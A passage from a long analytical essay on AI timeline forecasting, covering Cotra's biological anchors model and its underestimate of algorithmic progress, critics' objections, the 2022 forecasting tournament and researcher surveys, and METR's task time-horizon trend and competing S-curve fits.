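2. Spending has reached its limit, which is about $440 billion if the American economy grows by 3% a year. Together these buy 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP.
3. Algorithms have become about a thousand times more efficient, so this compute is worth 4.6 × 10^34 FLOP used with the algorithms of 2020.

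This is a little more than the medium-horizon anchor requires. The same calculation for earlier years shows that the two lines cross in 2044. The table repeats the calculation for every anchor, using the medians and weights from Epoch AI's guide to the report.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Affordable in (simplified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2037 |
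| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2040 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2044 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2054 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2070 |

(Alexander's review gives the short horizon 20% and the long one 15%.) The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low. Cotra's full model also spreads each requirement over a wide range and limits how far algorithms can improve, which pushes the later dates back.

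The compute requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the dates differ by only 43 years because affordable compute grows exponentially. A tenfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by only three or four years. An error in the growth rate matters much more because it compounds every year.

Tom Davidson, who had earlier estimated the chance of AGI from how long researchers had failed to build it, extended the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that AI would start to speed up research before it could do everything. His best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times more effective compute to perform all cognitive tasks than to readily perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. AI would help close this gap by improving chips and algorithms and by attracting investment. Adding this feedback moved the median forecast about ten years earlier,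 to 2043.

### The growth rates that followed

By 2025 there were five years of data with which to check the forecasts. John Crox compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander reported the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because the physical compute used in training grew 3.6-fold and algorithms improved 3-fold. (The forecast for the total happens to equal the measured growth in physical compute alone.)

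Cotra and Davidson came close in their forecasts of spending and the price of compute, which was impressive in 2020, when $1 billion for a training run sounded extravagant. They made a small error in not accounting for companies training their models for longer. Their large error was assuming that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year.

A requirement of around 10^35 FLOP was twelve factors of ten beyond GPT-3's 10^23. At a growth rate of *g* a year, the time needed to cover them is

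years = 12 / log10(*g*)

This gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Correcting that alone would shorten the 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth of physical compute would shorten them to 18.

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. A single growth rate leaves out the slowdown she expected after 2025, when spending would double only every two years. Her assumptions for that period together imply about 2.5-fold growth a year. At that rate, the twelve factors of ten would take 31 years.

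When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for full automation of the economy moved to about 2030. Alexander attributes this to the corrected growth rates, but Crox had also lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, because he estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The version of the model he started from gave 2040. The new growth rates alone moved this to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032. Crox admitted that the 2.5% estimate was hard to ground in data.

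Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived as of December 2026, but her original median is still 26 years away, so strictly speaking only her growth rates have proved wrong. Cotra (2022) abandoned that median herself in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a new median around 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and been surprised by how fast the field was moving. She has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone.

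### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from the OpenAI study that Davidson had used in 2021 to convert research into compute. In that study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold over that period, halving about every 16 months. Solvers for a standard set of planning problems improved at a similar pace, with the time they needed halving every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

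Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, for two sensible reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on these narrow, well-defined problems, whereas nobody could yet measure how efficiently they were training a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. But she wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", that she had spent the least time on this part of her forecast, and that some readers would reasonably adjust the figure the other way.

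The simplified calculation shows how much depended on it. These are the dates for the medium-horizon anchor, with everything else as Cotra assumed:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Where the figure comes from | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's adjusted estimate | 2044 |
| 1.7-fold | The image classifiers, unadjusted | 2038 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's later data | 2032 |

Cotra's adjustment accounts for half of the twelve-year error. The other half came from the study itself, which measured progress on image classifiers, a poor guide to the models that companies would build in the 2020s. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for matching AlexNet, an easy task, but many remained to be found for the most advanced language models.

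Alexander had tried changing the assumptions himself in 2022. He reweighted the anchors, cut the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, sped up algorithmic progress and slowed the fall in hardware prices. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But because he changed everything at once, the faster algorithms partly offset the changes that delayed the date. He also used a halving time of 18 months for algorithms, which was much slower than the progress that followed. A test like this can make a model look robust even when one input alone could move the median by a decade.

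Some readers doubt that a wrong input explains the forecast's error. In 2022 Alexander was already uneasy that four of Cotra's six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 despite their very different requirements, and that Metaculus forecasters also had a median of 2052. After his 2026 essay, a commenter suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had started with a higher figure for algorithms. Alexander replied that she had almost no other study to use and that most of her other inputs had turned out about right. This defends her starting figure well, but it is a weaker defence of her adjustment, which she chose freely and which moved the date later. No evidence about her motives could settle this, but an ordinary wrong guess is enough to explain the result.

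### The critics and how their objections fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec had also reasoned from the brain's computing power, but he considered only the power needed to run a brain-sized program and neglected the far greater amount needed to train one. A comparison with biology had already produced a date that was too early, and Yudkowsky argued that choosing a different biological quantity could produce almost any date. He saw no reason to think that the number of calculations in a brain, let alone in all the nematodes that ever lived, would match the number engineers needed.

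Alexander thinks the anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Someone who kept only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would have got nearly the same median. This answers the worry about the nematodes, but the remaining anchor still depends on a chain of rough estimates. David Schneider-Joseph found a problem with one of them, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated how much less efficient machine learning was than the brain by using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which suggested a gap of about 2.5 orders of magnitude. But these comparisons had little to do with the state of AI in 2020, and would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

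That is inconsistent with the rest of the model. At Cotra's own rate of progress, algorithms become about 250 times more efficient in twenty years. Someone who made the dialysis machine comparison in 2000 would have expected most of the gap to close by 2020, yet the same comparison in 2020 still gives the whole gap. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

Yudkowsky also argued that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods could not succeed before the 2050s, researchers would spend thirty years trying hard to find better ones. Cotra had partly anticipated this. She thought her model overstated the chance of success by early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by later dates, because the field would have found other routes by then.

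People disagree about whether such a shift has happened. Alexander sees only one important change since 2020, the reasoning models that arrived in 2024 and use more compute while answering, and he doesn't think they amount to a new paradigm. Others think they are exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before, so something other than larger training runs must explain much of the improvement. But reasoning models are still large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, so calling them a paradigm shift is a stretch.

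Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and right that this would be so whether existing methods worked quickly or someone replaced them. But he gave few numbers apart from a half-serious even-odds bet on 2030, so his forecast is hard to compare with hers. Daniel Kokotajlo is a better example of reaching an early date by explicit reasoning. He kept Cotra's framework, replaced her estimate of the compute required with his own, and arrived at about 2030.

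The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model, for all its complexity, depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will eventually be able to afford any requirement. This objection has mattered less than he expected, since most of the recent growth has come from spending and better algorithms. He added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This was the better criticism, although he offered it as a further reason to distrust the numbers and didn't say which way they were wrong.

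Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident, because it used single values instead of ranges for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) makes the same point more strongly, and suggests that with reasonable uncertainty about these inputs, the forecast might hardly narrow down the date.

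This criticism has held up best. If Cotra had treated 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold progress as equally likely, the medium-horizon anchor alone would have given dates of 2044, 2038 and 2032. Her actual model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. A range would have been no less rigorous, since she had already said the figure was a guess.

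### How reliable is the threefold figure?

The new estimate of algorithmic progress is better than the old one but still indirect. Researchers can count chips and dollars, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute old and new methods need for the same result. The estimate therefore depends on which result they choose and how large the models are.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, shows the difficulty because it does better than earlier designs at today's scale but worse in small models. A study of only small models would underestimate its benefit, and its advantage in large models depends partly on having the compute to build them. Other improvements, such as careful tuning, may help one family of models but not another. Some critics of Epoch AI's approach think it overstates progress for reasons like these, and Crox's most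 cautious scenario assumes progress of 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

The Biological Anchors model multiplies compute by algorithmic progress as though they were independent. If the best new methods work only at large scale, or if researchers need large computers to discover them, as Hanson suggested, then slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Crox thought that training compute could keep growing four- or fivefold a year only until about 2030, after which each generation of data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

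Growth of 10.7-fold a year covers just over half of the twelve factors of ten in the six years to the end of 2026. At that rate, the rest would take less than six more years. If compute and algorithms each slowed to 1.5-fold growth a year, the rest would take more than sixteen years, delaying the date to the 2040s.

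## How expert surveys and a forecasting tournament fared

Cotra's forecast was wrong largely because she misjudged how fast algorithms would improve. Asking many people should reduce such individual errors, unless everyone makes the same mistake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a large tournament for AI specialists and skilled general forecasters. Some of its questions now have answers, so it offers a rare test of whether cautious forecasts about AI were accurate.

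### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 people about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on prediction. They earned that record mostly on questions about politics and economics, over periods of up to two years. The others were experts. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

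The tournament used the label "expert" loosely when it came to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he came across only a small fraction of the participants. He had the impression that a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk was enough to qualify as an expert. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The experts may therefore have already expected more from AI than the superforecasters when they signed up, and their results are weak evidence of how well the engineers who build AI would have done.

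The AI questions covered test scores, the cost of training runs and the arrival of machines with broad abilities. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers on the last of these:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Will Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists by 2030? | 1% | 9% |
| By 2050? | 20.5% | 46% |
| By 2100? | 75% | 87% |
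| When will "advanced AI" exist? | 2060 | 2046 |

Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, and the organisers used his opinion to avoid defining AGI themselves. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Only five AI specialists answered the questions about Bostrom and nine gave a date for advanced AI, so replacing a few of them could have changed these medians a lot.

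Participants discussed their forecasts in teams over four stages and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. The organisers could not wait for the outcome of forecasts for dates after 2030, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Superforecasters were better at this, but Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting each other's answers, and many of them already knew one another's views. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

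### How the AI forecasts turned out

The first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the forecasts. Four of them concerned what AI could do. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

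| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists came closer than the other group every time, and on average they gave the real outcome two and a half times as much probability. But they still underestimated AI, never giving the real outcome as much as a 50% chance.

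If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' about 1 in 500, which would favour the specialists by 65 to 1. But the results were not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the specialists by only two to four to one, which is still useful evidence but could be luck.

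The superforecasters also underestimated spending on training. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten cites a leak that put the cost of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $63 million. Hadshar reports that when the Institute fed some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2080. Those answers assumed even slower growth than Cotra had, and Cotra's growth rates were already too slow.

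### Where caution worked

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

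Climate technology was where people expected too much. The superforecasters' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected far too much from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air:

| Carbon dioxide captured in 2024 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Experts' median forecast | 600,000 |
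| Superforecasters' median forecast | 320,000 |
| Actual amount | 10,000 |

In 2022, the specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

### What AI researchers say when asked for a date

The tournament's AI specialists were few and unusual, but other surveys have questioned far more researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15% of those they contacted. In their survey, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved up from 2060 to 2047.

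The move is remarkable because the date had barely changed until then. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported 2060 from a 2019 survey that used a slightly easier definition. Among 49 people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although a sample that small could have produced the shift by chance. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and are the obvious explanation for the sudden change, though no survey question tested this.

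Most respondents differ from one survey to the next. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues, up from two in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two venues held very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably didn't cause the shift.

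The answers about particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier. It is hard to see why machines should master everything thirteen years sooner if they will master the typical task only one year sooner. The launch of ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their detailed expectations, which would fit Hanson's distrust of answers to distant and abstract questions.

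Nobody can check the 2047 forecast yet, but forecasts for some individual tasks can already be checked. In 2023 the researchers thought that AI would take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve famous open problems such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. By 2026 Christiano was describing mathematics as something AI had already automated. The researchers had ranked these tasks among the hardest, harder than wiring a new house, and their forecasts were wrong by about two decades.

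Forecasts for easier tasks sometimes changed a lot before anyone knew the outcome. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues found that this forecast had moved to 2034, though the forecast for human-level machines had hardly changed. They suggest that new language models caused the shift.

### How much the wording matters

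Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of researchers when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every *task*. The 2016 survey had shown a similar gap. Its persistence is embarrassing because occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job.

The two questions also differed in other ways. People who were asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only feasibility. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

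A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the years in which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. On the question about all tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

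The tournament's forecasts were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy to the same extent. Yet they had earlier given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. Hadshar found another inconsistency within the follow-up. Only about 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by 2072.

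These effects make the surveys a poor guide to the date, but the surveys are better at showing how opinion is changing, because asking the same question each time should produce roughly the same distortion. The 2023 forecasts support this. Even the slower version gave a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years from both versions combined in 2022. The date for occupations also moved 48 years earlier.

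### The newest surveys

Opinion has kept moving in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, and *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares their answers in its first and eighth rounds. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The experts also forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, with a median of 2050. That is later than 2047, but different people answered a different question, so the two dates do not show a trend.

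80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable.

Economists remain much more cautious about AI's economic effects. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) describes a survey in which the Institute asked them to assume that by 2030 AI would outperform the best people in research, coding and leadership, and handle nearly all physical tasks. Even then, they expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults still in the labour force, compared with about 61% today. AI experts expected larger effects but also thought most people would still be working.

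Schubert doubts that the economists fully took in the scenario, and it is strange to suppose that machines can do nearly everything and then forecast an economy much like the present one. But the participation rate they forecast, 55%, would be the lowest since the 1940s. A commenter, Jacob Peacock, pointed out that the rate has stayed between 58% and 67% over that time and that even the pandemic lowered it by only about three points. The economists may also be right that adoption is slow, which is compatible with the survey's assumption about what machines can do.

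### Forecasts that expected too much

The 2022 tournament is one sample, and other forecasters have made the opposite mistake or no consistent mistake. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, also published by Open Philanthropy, checked where the true answers fell within the ranges that Metaculus forecasters had given. If the forecasts had been consistently too slow, the answers would have bunched at the fast end. They were spread evenly, which gave no sign of bias in either direction, though a test like this can miss a modest one. When forecasters expected too much progress, they usually missed badly, with the true value more likely to fall in the slowest tenth of their range than in the rest of the slower half.

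A survey at the turn of 2025 tested people who were already convinced that AI was moving fast. Its 421 respondents were mostly newcomers to the field who followed the newsletter of the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results for the end of that year:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
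|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
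| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The first two forecasts were too fast, the next two were almost exact and the last three were too slow. Some respondents had argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified would quickly reach their ceiling because companies were training models specifically for such tasks. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning was sound and isn't sure why the prediction failed. The error on revenue was much larger. Respondents underestimated AI sales by half, which is surprising given their enthusiasm about AI.

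### Biased against change, or compared with the wrong things?

One explanation for the superforecasters' results is that base rates are biased against fast change. A long record consists mostly of ordinary years, so anyone who relies on it will be late to notice when the pace picks up. The researchers' forecasts show the same delay, since their date for human-level machines stayed near 2060 for six years while language models improved enormously. But relying on base rates also prevents many false alarms. It helped the tournament's participants on questions about disasters that did not happen, and relying on them slightly more would have improved their hydrogen forecasts.

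The other explanation is that the superforecasters used a poor reference class. One team wrote that AI had been around for some 75 years, "with many optimistic predictions in that time period", and McCluskey found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the old hype again. They had in mind a record of promises about human-level AI, which is relevant to a forecast for 2060. But the failure of Simon's predictions doesn't help predict how many competition problems a language model will solve in two years. The natural comparison for that is how quickly scores on similar tests have risen.

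The 2025 survey supports this second explanation. Its respondents did well on most of the tests, and many started from recent rates of improvement. They did worst on Cybench, where Epoch AI found that many had argued from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend. The simple trend rule that nobody beat in the tournament is also a kind of outside view, because it uses only the past record. So the failure on AI counts against taking base rates from the history of AI's promises when a more specific record is available, but not against base rates in general.

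This argument has two limits. First, McCluskey's account is one person's impression, and the tournament's organisers concluded that superforecasters' doubts about AI *risk* did not come mainly from expecting progress to stall. Second, the best reference class is much easier to identify afterwards. In 2022 the tests were new and had short records, and a forecaster who extended every promising trend would have made some bad mistakes.

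It is no longer obvious which forecast is the cautious one. Schubert argues that people who distrust speculation used to have good reason to expect a long wait for human-level AI, but that a long wait would now require strong trends in ability and revenue to break. A commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that no trend continues without a cause, and that extending a chart without naming the cause is not empirical. Both are reasonable objections, Schubert's to predicting a slowdown merely because slowdowns are normal, and Bouchard's to using a few years of sales to predict the year human-level AI will arrive.

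The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on MATH and the olympiad, but success at forecasting a year or two ahead is only a weak reason to prefer their date of 2046 to the superforecasters' 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

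## Extending the trend in how long a task AI can complete

In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend worked at least as well as the typical participant's judgement. The best-known trend in AI today is the growth of its time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a stated success rate. Length here means the time a human expert takes to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures time horizons by giving people and AI models the same tasks.

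### How METR measures a time horizon

Most tests of AI stop being useful after a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers then move to a harder test, but nobody can say how many points on the new test equal a point on the old one.

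METR avoids this by placing every task on one scale, the time a person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
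2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on a computer, attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the scores, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as the tasks get longer.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *β* sets how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*), which is always shorter. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. That makes *β* about 0.8.

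A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times are those of someone new to a project, such as a contractor, and an employee who knew the code would often need less. Length only partly determines difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

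### The doubling time

When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could do tasks that took a programmer two seconds, and by 2025 the best models could do tasks of about an hour. METR later enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 of the models again. These are the doubling times at 50% success, with METR's 95% intervals where it gives them:

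| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using the old results for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times get shorter down each column, which suggests that progress has sped up. In the rows from 2023 and from 2024, they are also shorter in the right column than in the left, although the two columns cover much the same models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

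Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this on seven models with results from both collections. Across these models, a doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. This alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to 137. So most of the change from 165 days to 131 (4.3 months) probably comes from the switch to new tasks, not from an acceleration in AI. Seven models are too few to estimate the effect precisely, though, and Costa's interval nearly includes no effect.

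Another method gives a similar rate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place the models on a single scale of capability. The best models rose steadily on that scale, at a pace equivalent to a time horizon that doubles every four or five months. The researchers used METR's data to convert capability into hours, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

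### From twelve hours to a working month

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

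A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. At 4.3 months each they take about 16 months, and at seven months each about 27. The starting point matters as much as the rate:

| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doublings needed | At 4.3 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 22 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 16 months | 27 months |
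| 66 hours | 1.3 | 6 months | 9 months |

The middle row gives June 2027 at the faster rate and May 2028 at the slower one. In 2025 METR predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, and both dates fall well within that period.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

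### A curve that levelled off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that the exponential trend may already be ending. It fits an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and puts the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR had said that it saw no sign of slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

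The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts for more than a 100% error on GPT-4's five-minute horizon. The S-curve therefore depended mostly on the last few models, whose horizons had risen in nearly a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits were not directly comparable.

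A logistic S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, the best models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, so a curve with its inflection point then would level off a little above three hours. On the revised tasks, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a horizon of about six hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve. The revised tasks give some recent models longer horizons, but this effect is too small to explain the difference.

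The same researchers also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-curve, so the product can keep growing fast after one levels off, until the other matures too. They put the inflection point for the basic models at November 2024 and for reasoning at June 2026. This version is much harder to reject, because METR's measurements became unreliable just as the second slowdown was due to begin.

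Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, ranked the simple S-curve first in a "Hall of Fame" of plateaus that forecasters had announced too early. Official forecasts of solar power came second, because they kept predicting that annual additions would level off while installations kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations' birth-rate projections for countries where the rate was falling came third. Each new projection had the decline easing off from about that date, but the decline continued. Alexander's examples show that forecasters can know a trend must bend and still know very little about when it will. But he picked them because the forecasters had failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. He was also a little unfair to the researchers, who had called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were.

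### Faster progress at Anthropic

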